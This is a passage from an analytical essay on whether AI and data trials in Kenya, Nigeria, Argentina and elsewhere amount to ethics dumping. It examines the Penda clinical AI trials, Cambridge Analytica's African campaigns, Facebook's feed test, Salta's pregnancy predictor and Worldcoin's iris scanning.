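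This can reverse a result. In an invented example, 1% of patients fail treatment at an easy clinic and 4% at a hard one, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 0.8% and 3.2%. The control group has 3,000 patients at the easy clinic and 1,000 at the hard one, so 70 of its 4,000 patients fail. The AI group has 1,000 at the easy clinic and 3,000 at the hard one, so 104 of its 4,000 fail. The AI group has more failures overall even though the tool helped at both clinics. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, though the numbers at each clinic were small.

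The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it is still uncertain. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, which could suggest to readers that treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only offers advice. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

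Six Kenyan family doctors also rated 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 plainly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and ignored it in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Most of the risk in these cases seems to have come from clinicians not fully following good advice. However, 42 doubtful alerts per 1,000 could still be a lot in a network this busy.

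An independent review linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they are more accurate when they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that the lack of a visible difference does not prove that care with the tool was equally safe.

OpenAI did not fund this trial or take part in its design or analysis, but it had given Penda free computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda, including its chief medical officer, Robert Korom, who had also led the rollout study. Less than a week after the last patient enrolled, Park (2025), in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, quoted Korom as saying that the earlier findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda".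 He added that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool.

If Penda already believed this during the trial, it is fair to ask why 51 clinicians were working without the tool. The trial's result answers most of that objection. Korom had been persuaded by evidence about errors in written notes, but any benefit to patients was too small for the trial to detect.

Outside experts have mostly praised the studies. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, told Park that the rollout study was what he had been waiting for, because most earlier work had not followed patients forward in real clinics. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who studies medical AI, was more cautious, telling NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight has to continue. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved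 clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Mateen, one of the trial's investigators, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", and his colleague Alastair Denniston said that AI can fit into clinics without undermining patients' trust. The trial is weak evidence for Denniston's claim, because patients never saw the tool and did not know whether their clinician had it.

### A doctor for every patient in Kano

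*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar tool at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, the city where Pfizer ran its Trovan trial. The researchers did not let the tool affect anyone's treatment. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank paid for the study. The ethics committees of Yale University and Kano State approved it, and patients gave informed consent.

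Each patient first saw a community health worker, who has less training than a doctor but is often the only clinician at a rural Nigerian clinic. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after getting feedback from a language model. Neither plan was used in the patient's care, and health workers had instructions not to give the patient a diagnosis or order any tests. A doctor then saw the patient, starting from the beginning, decided on the treatment and sent the patient home. Later the doctor compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one followed the feedback.

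The 660 patients therefore risked very little from bad advice, and some got better care than usual, since patients at one of the clinics normally see only a health worker. They also got extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, and the doctors flagged anyone whose results needed follow-up. The patients mainly gave up time, and some blood and urine.

The results were disappointing. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and reported that it helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The feedback slightly reduced the number of missing medicines but slightly increased the number of useless tests. It did not clearly reduce the harm the doctors expected the plans to cause.

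Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to university doctors who had not met the patients. These reviewers strongly preferred the revised plans, and the share in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients saw no clear improvement. The university doctors may have been better at judging long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, or the model may make notes look better to readers who have only the notes.

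This casts some doubt on the 16% and 13% drops in errors at Penda, because graders there also judged care from the record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and notes in the AI group were longer. This would also explain why the *Nature Medicine* trial found better notes but no clear gain for patients. However, the two tools were not identical, and the Nigerian study was much smaller.

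The Nigerian design has a serious limitation of its own. Because a doctor treated every patient, the study cannot show whether patients do better when a health worker has the tool and no doctor is available, which is the situation the tool is meant for. It also took a lot of doctors' time. The design would make a good first test of a new tool, before a trial like the one at Penda.

### Would a committee in the United States or Britain have allowed this?

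The Nigerian study is not ethics dumping, because Yale's committee approved it. Such approval is rarer than one might expect. The *Nature Medicine* trial had an American sponsor and several British investigators, but Agweyu and colleagues list only Kenyan approvals. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a trial should also be reviewed in the sponsor's country. An American or British committee would very likely have approved this one, since it had written consent and an independent safety board, and American committees have approved studies with much weaker safeguards.

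Between 2018 and 2019, a US trial randomised 6,030 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The hospitals' software detected the condition in all of them but alerted doctors about only some. According to *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs*, the ethics committees waived consent because the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare and because telling patients their diagnosis would have spoiled the comparison. Yale's committee waived consent for a later trial of kidney alerts on similar grounds. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* explains that asking for consent would have acted as a kind of alert.

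These trials hid warnings from control clinicians, as Penda did, and did not ask patients first, so it is hard to argue that Americans would never accept shadow mode. But the kidney alerts applied a single rule to a laboratory result that hospital doctors could look up themselves, while GPT-4o gives open-ended advice on any condition and can be wrong in ways nobody has anticipated. Doctors are also scarcer in sub-Saharan Africa, where Agweyu and colleagues put the supply at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A hidden warning is more dangerous to a patient if no senior colleague is likely to notice the same problem. An American committee that looked only at the design might call it minimal risk in both places, but one that considered these differences could reasonably decide that the risk was higher in Nairobi.

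Under US rules, an ethics committee would also have had to decide whether the study could practicably go ahead without a waiver of consent. The kidney researchers had a good case for a waiver, because asking for consent would have revealed the diagnosis. Penda did not have this problem, and 97% of patients agreed to take part in the later trial, which suggests that asking was feasible. Committees often interpret this requirement loosely for studies with tens of thousands of low-risk visits, so a waiver was still likely, though some committees would have wanted extra safeguards. In a University of Michigan trial of prescription alerts, described in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, the researchers emailed all the prescribers beforehand, let them opt out, and had a safety board review adverse events. The rollout study relied on Penda's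 own system for reporting safety problems.

The quality improvement label would not have made much difference. In the United States, a hospital that evaluates its own service for its own purposes usually falls outside the research rules, but a study that randomises clinicians and aims to inform other health systems usually falls within them. Britain's health service similarly separates research from "service evaluation", and treats random allocation as a sign of research. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes a British hospital trust that ran X-ray software as a service evaluation with only local approval, but no radiologist saw the results during the evaluation, so the software could not affect anyone's care. Penda showed the alerts to half of its clinicians, which a British committee would probably have treated as research. The Kenyan committee in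 effect did the same, since it reviewed the study in full.

An American committee would also have had to decide whether AI Consult was a medical device and so subject to further rules. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes this as a formal step even for tools that run silently. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, so the answer is not obvious. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

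It is also doubtful how far anyone exported the practice to Kenya. Penda is Kenyan, built AI Consult with its own records supplier, and had used it for a year before the rollout study. OpenAI was a sponsor, supplying the model and the money, but there is no sign that it brought the idea to Nairobi to escape American rules. Export is not an issue when a Kenyan team does everything. For example, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, who all worked at Kenyan institutions, built and tested a tool for newborn care at two public health facilities in Kenya (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 2026).

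Of the three foreign-funded studies, only the rollout study comes close to ethics dumping. Its patients arguably should have been told that software was checking their care and that some clinicians would not see its warnings. But the kidney trials suggest that American patients might not have been told either.

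## Which AI trials were never treated as research?

Penda's studies had protocols, investigators and an ethics committee. But companies and governments also test software on whole electorates, a country's Facebook users or the girls of a poor district, and call it campaigning, product development or public policy. Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy, lists "beta testing" on vulnerable people without informed consent among nine forms of what she calls digital extractivism in Africa (Stanford HAI, *Neema Iyer*, 2022). The standard example in writing on ethics dumping is Cambridge Analytica's election work in Kenya and Nigeria.

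### Cambridge Analytica in Kenya and Nigeria

Cambridge Analytica was a brand of SCL, a British group that worked for armed forces on psychological operations and ran election campaigns around the world. It became notorious in March 2018, when newspapers reported that it had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' permission. Mohamed and colleagues write that the firm beta-tested algorithmic tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. They also say, without citing a source, that it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's.

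The timing does not fit the idea that the Kenyan and Nigerian elections were rehearsals for the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. Kenya voted in August 2017, after both. Nigeria voted in March 2015, when the firm had already built tools for American voters. According to a letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), SCL signed a contract in June 2014 with a company owned by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz collected Facebook data. By that autumn, SCL had data on about 2.1 million American voters and had commissioned campaign software for that year's US midterm elections.

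African Arguments' *Corporate weaponization of social media platforms threatens democracy* (2020) places the field test earlier, in Kenya's 2013 election, and dates Cambridge Analytica's incorporation to 31 December 2013, "two months before" that vote. But Kenyans elected Uhuru Kenyatta in March 2013, according to Snopes' *Privacy Advocates Criticize Kenyan Government's Hiring Cambridge Analytica* (2017), so the company did not exist yet. SCL did work on that campaign, but Christopher Wylie, the former research director who exposed the firm, told British members of Parliament that SCL had no data assets before he joined in June 2013, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Whatever SCL tested on Kenyans that year was therefore probably not the data-driven targeting that later made it famous.

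The fullest account of the Kenyan work is Sunday Nation's *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* (2020), which draws on company emails. Before Kenyatta launched a new party in May 2012, the firm conducted 47,000 interviews about voters' opinions of the government, their trust in politicians and the International Criminal Court, which had charged Kenyatta over violence after the 2007 election. The firm also took credit for his campaign's theme, manifesto, website, media strategy and monthly polls, and one manager wrote that it had done everything "down to campaign T-shirts". For 2017 it asked for 328 million shillings, just over $3 million.

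The EastAfrican's *Revealed* reports that Mark Turnbull, a managing director, made similar boasts to an undercover reporter, saying the firm had rebranded the party twice and written all the speeches. These claims come from people trying to sell the firm's services. The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* calls African elections a testing ground but says it is unclear exactly what the firm did in either Kenyan campaign.

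Kenyans also blamed the firm for things that others had done. In 2017 anonymous websites attacked Kenyatta's rival, Raila Odinga, and advertisements for them filled Google search results. Privacy International, a British campaign group, traced the sites to Harris Media, an American company. A memo circulated that autumn about Cambridge Analytica's role was false, according to Global Voices' *Data and Democracy* (2017).

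In Nigeria, a billionaire paid the firm an estimated £2 million to attack Muhammadu Buhari, who was challenging President Goodluck Jonathan, and Israeli hackers supplied emails stolen from Buhari, according to Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica tried to sway Nigeria's last elections with Buhari's hacked emails*. *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* alleges that staff used the stolen material to spread rumours about Buhari's health, and that the firm made a video of graphic violence to frighten his likely supporters away from voting. AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor, told Parliament that it had refused to advertise the video.

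Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, said he had exaggerated his firm's methods to win business. Leaked emails published later make that harder to believe. According to ICIR, a Nigerian investigative news outlet, they show a Cambridge Analytica employee putting Tal Hanan, an Israeli who sold covert election services, in touch with the firm's team in Nigeria. The News Nigeria (2018) dates another common charge, that SCL held rallies to discourage Nigerians from voting, to the 2007 election.

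Little of this involved machine learning, as far as anyone has shown. The ICO examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found that SCL's analysts relied mostly on free, widely used software to predict voters' personalities and party loyalties, largely from data about Americans. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower", and some SCL staff doubted the models.

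The ICO's letter does not mention Kenya or Nigeria. This is weak evidence that nothing happened there, since the investigators concentrated on Kogan's data, and Byline Times (2020) rightly pointed out that the letter was limited in scope. There is some direct evidence from Kenya. In The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*, researchers studying African elections describe setting up several Facebook profiles before the 2017 vote and finding that every profile saw the same attacks on Odinga, whatever the user's supposed background. A handful of profiles could miss a small targeted campaign, but not the mass manipulation that the firm advertised.

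Even where the firm had models, they may not have shaped what voters saw. Brittany Kaiser, a former business development director, told the propaganda researcher Emma Briant that staff sorted voters into groups and then decided for themselves what each group wanted to hear, which Kaiser called "guesswork" (*Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*).

There is also no good evidence that the campaigns worked. Jonathan became the first sitting Nigerian president to lose an election. Kenyatta won twice, but narrowly in 2013, and in 2017 the Supreme Court annulled the first vote and the opposition boycotted the rerun. The researchers in The Conversation point out that most Kenyans were not on Facebook and got their news mainly from radio, and that Kenyan politicians were already frightening voters about Odinga in 2007, with flyers that put his head on the body of the Ugandan dictator Idi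 Amin. *The big Cambridge Analytica lie in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections*, a column in Nation, called the firm "overrated", which seems right.

The firm's emails suggest that it chose these countries because it was looking for customers. In 2014 a manager proposed using the Kenyan work to win business in Ethiopia. In 2016 staff planned to invite Kenyatta to a New York summit, along with other candidates who had elections within two years. In Nigeria, a rich client hired the firm.

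The best evidence that SCL sought out countries with weak laws is the ICO's finding that it planned to move its data offshore to escape the regulator, though it closed before it could. This shows the firm was willing to avoid British rules, but it made the plan while under investigation, years after it first worked in Kenya. Weak laws did make its work easier. Africanews' *Can Africa's internet users be protected from data exploitation* (2018) reported that only 14 African countries had data protection laws, and that nine of those had no regulator. In The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death*, the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola argued that Kenya and Nigeria had fewer safeguards against manipulation. But this doesn't show that SCL chose where to work because the laws were weak.

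Most of the Kenyan work, such as polling and speechwriting, is ordinary politics in Britain, but hacking a candidate's email and making a video of killings to keep people from voting are not. SCL therefore probably exported practices that Britain would have rejected, but these were campaign tricks, and nobody has shown that it was testing anything. Wylie's description of the firm as "modern-day colonialism", a rich company profiting from democracies that were not yet well established, fits the evidence better than ethics dumping does. New evidence may still change this conclusion, because British members of Parliament said that they could not investigate the foreign campaigns, and by January 2020 no African government's inquiry had produced results.

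### Facebook's feed test in six countries

Facebook's main feed normally mixes posts from friends with posts from pages that the user follows, such as newspapers, charities and shops. In October 2017, Facebook ran an experiment that moved the pages' posts into a separate feed called Explore for users in Sri Lanka, Guatemala, Bolivia, Cambodia, Serbia and Slovakia. A page's posts then appeared in the main feed only if a friend shared them or the page paid for an advertisement.

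Filip Struhárik, a journalist at the Slovak newspaper *Denník N*, measured the effect with data from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned. He found that the 60 largest Slovak media pages were getting about a quarter as many likes, comments and shares as before. In Guatemala, the news site Soy502 said it had lost 66% of its traffic. Engagement and traffic are different measures, but both fell sharply. A fall this steep across Slovakia's largest media pages suggests that the test covered most users there rather than a small sample.

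Some publishers could absorb the loss, but others had few alternatives. Stevan Dojčinović, who edits the Serbian investigative site KRIK, wrote in the *New York Times* that his outlet depended on Facebook because the main broadcasters would not carry its reporting. He told Facebook's founder that "my democracy isn't your laboratory". In Cambodia the test coincided with a crackdown. The independent *Cambodia Daily* had closed in September 2017, and the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in November. Nobody measured whether Cambodians knew less about these events because of the test, and doing so afterwards would have been difficult.

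Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said surveyed users were less satisfied with what they saw and that the separate feeds had not helped them connect more with friends and family. He also acknowledged that the company had made it harder for people to reach important information and had not communicated the test clearly.

Slovakia does not fit the label of ethics dumping well, because it is a high-income EU member. Facebook was therefore not avoiding poor countries' critics or European law. The other five were middle-income countries. All six were small markets for Facebook, so annoying their users carried little risk for the company, and that may explain the choice better than national income does. United States law would not have prevented the same test there. In January 2018, while the test was still running, Facebook announced that it would show fewer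 publishers' posts to all users, including Americans. That change was milder, but Facebook did not ask those users for consent either.

AI was also a small part of the experiment. Facebook used machine learning to rank posts, but it was testing a rule about which posts could appear in the main feed at all. The harm came from one company's control over how people in several countries found news.

### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

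The Argentine province of Salta built a machine learning system with Microsoft. In April 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, announced on television that it could identify, five or six years ahead and by name and address, girls who were "86% predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers. The province's early childhood ministry had gathered the data through surveys in poor neighbourhoods in 2016 and 2017. The surveys covered about 200,000 people, including some 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, and recorded details such as ethnicity, disability and whether the home had hot water.

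A Microsoft engineer had posted the method online, so the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires could check it. Its researchers found that the reported accuracy was inflated because the test data included near-duplicates of records used to train the program. This error is easy to make when the outcome is rare.

In an invented example, a survey covers 1,000 girls, of whom 100 have been pregnant. Programs often learn poorly from rare cases, so the developer adds eight slightly altered copies of each pregnant girl's record. There are now 900 records with a pregnancy and 900 without. The developer shuffles them, trains the program on half and tests it on the rest.

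Suppose the program predicts "pregnant" only when a record closely matches a pregnant girl's record from training. It scores close to 100%, because nearly every pregnant record in the test half has a copy in the training half. The program is then used on 100 new girls, ten of whom will become pregnant. None of them matches a stored record, so it predicts "not pregnant" for all 100 and misses all ten pregnancies. The developer could have avoided the misleading score by setting aside the test girls' records before copying any.

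The Buenos Aires researchers raised two further problems that better testing would not have fixed. The survey recorded girls' circumstances at the time of the interview, when some were already pregnant or had been. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the program needed data on those girls' lives five years earlier. Without it, the program might treat being out of school as a predictor of pregnancy, when many girls had left school because they were pregnant. The answers were also likely to be biased, because families may hide a teenager's pregnancy from an official at the door, especially if it ended in an abortion, which was illegal in most cases in Argentina at the time.

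Even if the program had been accurate, officials would have had to decide what to do with a list of girls. The useful responses, such as sex education and contraception, do not require names and addresses. Reporters for *Wired* found in 2022 that nobody had formally assessed the system's effects on the girls. By then Brazil's government had agreed with Microsoft to try the system there.

It is debatable whether anyone exported this practice, since Salta's government wanted the system and promoted it. American officials also make predictions about poor families. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, but the county commissioned and published an ethical analysis and outside evaluations. Salta's system had no such checks, and Microsoft publicised it anyway. This is a more plausible case of ethics dumping than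 Cambridge Analytica, although the standard Microsoft failed to apply abroad was good practice in the United States, not a legal requirement.

### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced it would bring its chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, serving over a million students. Five months earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The company also said it would work with the government on new methods and data sets for using AI in classrooms, which comes close to a description of research.

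El Salvador's announcement about Grok is not evidence of harm, and rich countries are doing similar things. Estonia began giving upper secondary students access to ChatGPT in 2025, through a public programme that involves university researchers. It is therefore more useful to compare how the two countries plan to find out whether the chatbots help or harm students. If every school in El Salvador gets Grok and nobody measures learning beforehand or keeps a comparison group, the country could learn very little from what could be the largest trial of its kind.

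### Why no ethics committee had a say

American rules on human research mostly apply to studies that federal agencies fund or conduct, with separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Facebook and Microsoft used their own money. Many universities apply the federal rules to all their research, but companies do not have to unless they take federal funds or need a regulator's approval for a product.

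Most of the other trials fall outside the definition of research. US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", so whether a project counts depends on its purpose. SCL's 47,000 interviews were systematic, but they were for one client. Facebook wanted to know whether to change its own product, and Salta wanted to direct its social services. If a Slovak university had persuaded Facebook to move publishers' posts to study how people get their news, the university would have had to consider ethics review, even though the users' experience would have been the same.

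Extending review to every commercial test, but not to untested changes, would discourage companies from measuring results, as with consent at Penda's clinics. Salta is an example of what can happen when nobody checks. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019, from 16 studies with 5,873 participants, that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy imposed on everyone without a test. It might be better to base review on what a change could do to people, whether or not anyone calls it a test. Facebook could then still change the colour of a button freely, but cutting a country off from much of its news would need outside scrutiny.

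Users' acceptance of the terms of service, which companies usually point to, can mean little. The terms of Kogan's quiz allowed his company to sell the data, but, as Wylie argued, a user cannot consent on behalf of a friend. About 300,000 people used the quiz, while Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million. By that estimate, more than 99% of them had never seen the terms. Facebook's own consent for the mood experiment was no better, since the company did not add the word "research" to its data policy until four months after running it. In Salta, families answered a government survey about their living conditions, but they did not agree by doing so to let a program predict their daughters' pregnancies.

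In 2015 Kogan asked Cambridge University for permission to use his data in academic research. The university's ethics committee refused, partly because the quiz takers' friends had not consented. By then his company had already supplied SCL with data on American voters, and the committee had no authority over what the company sold. Wylie told Parliament that SCL dealt with Cambridge academics individually, without any formal agreement with the university, which he called "a grey area".

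## How has biometric data been collected from poor and displaced people?

The Facebook users whose data reached SCL could at least close their accounts, but someone whose iris or fingerprint data leaks has no similar option. A biometric system usually stores a template, a string of numbers that software calculates from an image of part of the body. For an iris, the standard method turns the pattern of the coloured ring into about 2,000 ones and zeros. Two scans of the same eye never match perfectly, because the light and angle change, so the software counts the digits that differ. Scans of different eyes differ in about half of their digits, and the software treats two scans as the same eye if fewer than about a third differ.

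An iris template is harder to protect than a password because two scans of the same eye differ slightly. A website can store passwords in scrambled form because each user types exactly the same characters every time, but ordinary scrambling would make two scans of one eye look unrelated. After a leak, the website can ask everyone for a new password, but people can't replace their irises. Anyone who holds a template may be able to recognise its owner in other databases for life. In 2012 Javier Galbally and colleagues built artificial iris images from stored templates, and these usually fooled commercial matching software.

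### Worldcoin's field test

The largest collection of iris scans by a private company began as a giveaway of a new cryptocurrency, Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the San Francisco company Tools for Humanity to give the currency to everyone on Earth. To stop people claiming it twice, the company built the Orb, a chrome ball that photographs their eyes. Cryptography Engineering (2023) noted that catching repeat claims was still the only use for the scans. The project, now called World, has since started selling proof that a user is human to banks trying to prevent fraud, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

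Software that catches repeat claims must be very accurate, because it has to compare each new iris with every stored one. If it wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, each newcomer to a database of a billion people would match about 1,000 strangers. Tools for Humanity therefore needed many iris scans to train its software, and it started collecting them long before the currency existed. By March 2022 it had scanned 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing, as Guo and Renaldi reported in *MIT Technology Review* that April.

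Guo and Renaldi's team interviewed more than 35 people in six countries about Worldcoin. In the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, a furniture maker's mother woke him early for what she thought was a social assistance giveaway at the local Islamic school. The head of the school said that many villagers thought the government was running the event. He also said that a local official had paid about 14 cents for each person scanned, using money from the company of Worldcoin's top Indonesian operator. In Kenya, a recent graduate named Bryan Mtembei earned 44 cents per scan and signed up between 150 and 200 people. His only instruction was to bring in more people. A security guard in Chile ticked a box agreeing to terms in English, which he could not read.

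None of the people interviewed had clearly heard that they were test users, that their images would train the company's software, or that they could ask for deletion. The company did not put a link to its consent form in the app until late 2021, at least a year into the test. The investigation concluded that it had "failed to obtain meaningful informed consent", in the words quoted in Context's *What is Worldcoin and what does it mean for our privacy?*

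BuzzFeed News published an investigation the same week, based on internal documents and interviews with eight operators. The company normally paid operators $3 per sign-up and took back the Orbs of those who signed up fewer than 500 people in each of two consecutive weeks. Participants got a voucher for $20 in a currency that did not yet exist. When asked about the English-only forms, the company said operators explained them in local languages. But operators paid per sign-up earn less if they take the time to explain the forms carefully.

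Alex Blania, the chief executive, admitted that communication could have been clearer. He told Guo and Renaldi that they were looking at a young company's testing operation, "a few people trying to make something work". The company called most of the problems isolated incidents and insisted that participants had been fully informed.

Worldcoin's iris scanning fits the definition of ethics dumping better than Cambridge Analytica's work in Africa. The company called it a test and used the scans to train a neural network. The German subsidiary that developed the Orb, the scanning device, was subject to European law, which requires explicit and informed consent for biometric data. A German regulator would not have accepted a consent form the signer could not read.

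The evidence that the company targeted poor countries is more mixed. It also scanned people in Germany, Norway and France, and said it wanted a sample that represented the world. Of its 24 countries, 14 were developing, which is roughly the share of all countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. But $20 is worth far more to a villager in West Java than to a Norwegian, and an offer that seems to come from the government is harder to turn down.

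### The Kenyan judgment

Kenya's data protection regulator learned of the scanning in March 2022 and wrote to the company, Tools for Humanity. Their correspondence appears in the High Court judgment *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (Kenya Law, 2025). The company replied that the first stage of its plan was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". In June, the regulator told it to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis. The company stopped scanning in July, but on 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead despite the instruction. Its German subsidiary's certificate of registration as a data controller is dated the next day. A data controller is a body that decides how to use personal data.

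Worldcoin launched in July 2023, and large crowds gathered in Nairobi for tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. By the end of the month the company had registered 2.1 million people worldwide, according to Fortune (2023). Quartz reported that fraudsters in the queues were giving newcomers who had no way to cash in their tokens $7 for about $60 worth. The government suspended the iris scanning on 2 August, and later that month a Nairobi court ordered a halt to any new data processing, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

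In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled for the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, and four other organisations. She found that the companies had:

- started collecting irises and faces before registering with the regulator;
- failed to carry out a proper assessment of the risks to people's data;
- sent the data abroad without showing that it would be protected there;
- used the Orb without the approval that Kenya requires for communications equipment;
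- relied on consent that was not free, specific or informed.

She noted that operators had installed the app and accepted the terms for some users, and that the company had treated a single agreement as consent to many uses. She also held that consent was not freely given because users were offered tokens, and described the scheme as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens".

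The first two points seem decisive, because nobody can give informed consent by having someone else press the button. The point about payment is weaker. The judge reasoned that people might have felt they had to agree to get the reward, but the same is true of paid volunteers in drug trials, and ethics committees allow those payments within limits. Philosophers disagree about when an offer to a needy person becomes exploitative. A stronger judgment would have explained why $50 was too much here, or why iris scans should not be sold at any price.

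The court gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. On 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, the regulator announced that they had done so, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). The court awarded no money, and each side paid its own costs. Prosecutors had already closed a criminal inquiry, according to The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*. Deletion also could not undo any training already done on Kenyans' eye scans, and the judge did not order the company to retrain its software.

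### Orders elsewhere, and the company's answers

Other regulators acted both before and after the Kenyan judgment, several of them in rich places.

| Regulator | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Temporary ban on collecting data, after complaints about poor information and scans of minors |
| Portugal | March 2024 | 90-day ban, on similar grounds |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Ended scanning; found the face and iris images unnecessary |
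| South Korea | September 2024 | Fines of about 1.1 billion won ($830,000), mainly for not telling people enough |
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | Ordered a proper deletion procedure and the erasure of some data |
| Brazil | January 2025 | Banned rewards for scans |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspended the service |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Ordered a halt, partly because payment had influenced consent |
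| Colombia | October 2025 | Ordered the operation to close for good |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Ordered a halt and the deletion of 1.2 million people's data |

The regulators' orders in rich places suggest that the company's failings were not confined to poor countries. They also show that these regulators would not accept the practice, which is the other half of the definition of ethics dumping.

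The company's approach to deletion has changed. In 2022 it promised to erase its iris images once the software was good enough, but gave no date. After the launch, the Orb deleted the images by default and the company kept the templates. In 2024 it started splitting each template between separate organisations. In a simplified version, the template is a string of 0s and 1s. For each digit, the software picks a 0 or 1 at random and sends it to the first organisation, then sends the second only a record of whether the real digit matches the random one. Either organisation's record alone is as uninformative as a series of coin tosses, but together the two can calculate how far a new scan differs from an old one without reassembling the template.

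*I sold my iris; now what?* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that, on this basis, the company says it does not store personal data, including iris data. The splitting makes a leak much less dangerous. Whether it makes the data anonymous is less clear, because the system works only if it recognises an eye it has seen before. The company appealed against the Bavarian order partly to settle this question.

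Worldcoin denies paying for iris scans and describes them as first steps towards a worldwide identity and financial network, according to Primicias' *Así funciona Worldcoin, empresa que escanea el iris con una esfera*. Many participants saw it differently. Lucas Real, a 22-year-old from the outskirts of Buenos Aires, wrote in Orato's *Easy money or desperation?* (2023) that he felt demeaned but needed the money. In Indonesia in 2025, the tokens were worth between 300,000 and 800,000 rupiah (about $18 to $49), according to Dhanya (2025), in *Academic Warns of 'Data Colonialism' Risk Behind Worldcoin's Retina Scans*. Brazil's order let the company continue scanning unpaid volunteers, but it paused scanning there soon afterwards, which suggests that the money mattered a good deal.

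### Iris scans for food in Jordan

Refugees who depend on aid have much more to lose by refusing a scan than people in Nairobi, who would miss only the reward for using the Orb. In 2016 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, introduced iris payment in the supermarkets of Zaatari, a camp in Jordan that housed nearly 80,000 Syrians. The shopper looks into a scanner at the till. Software from the company IrisGuard compares the eye with the registration records of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, checks the family's balance and approves the purchase within seconds. In 2017 WFP started recording such payments on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, beginning with 10,000 people in Azraq camp.

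With iris scans, refugees no longer had to carry cards or remember PINs. Nobody can steal or lose an iris as they can a payment card, and donors can be more confident that the food money reaches the right family. But once the scanners had replaced the cards, anyone who refused to be scanned would have needed a special arrangement to buy food.

The preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there is between an aid agency and the refugees it serves. UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy also allows the agency to use data without consent where this is necessary for its mandate. That seems the more honest approach. If people cannot realistically refuse, the agency should defend the scan as necessary and have to show that a card would not do. The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in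 its 2019 biometrics policy, which favours keeping the biometric template on a card that the person carries, so that there is no central database to leak or hand over.

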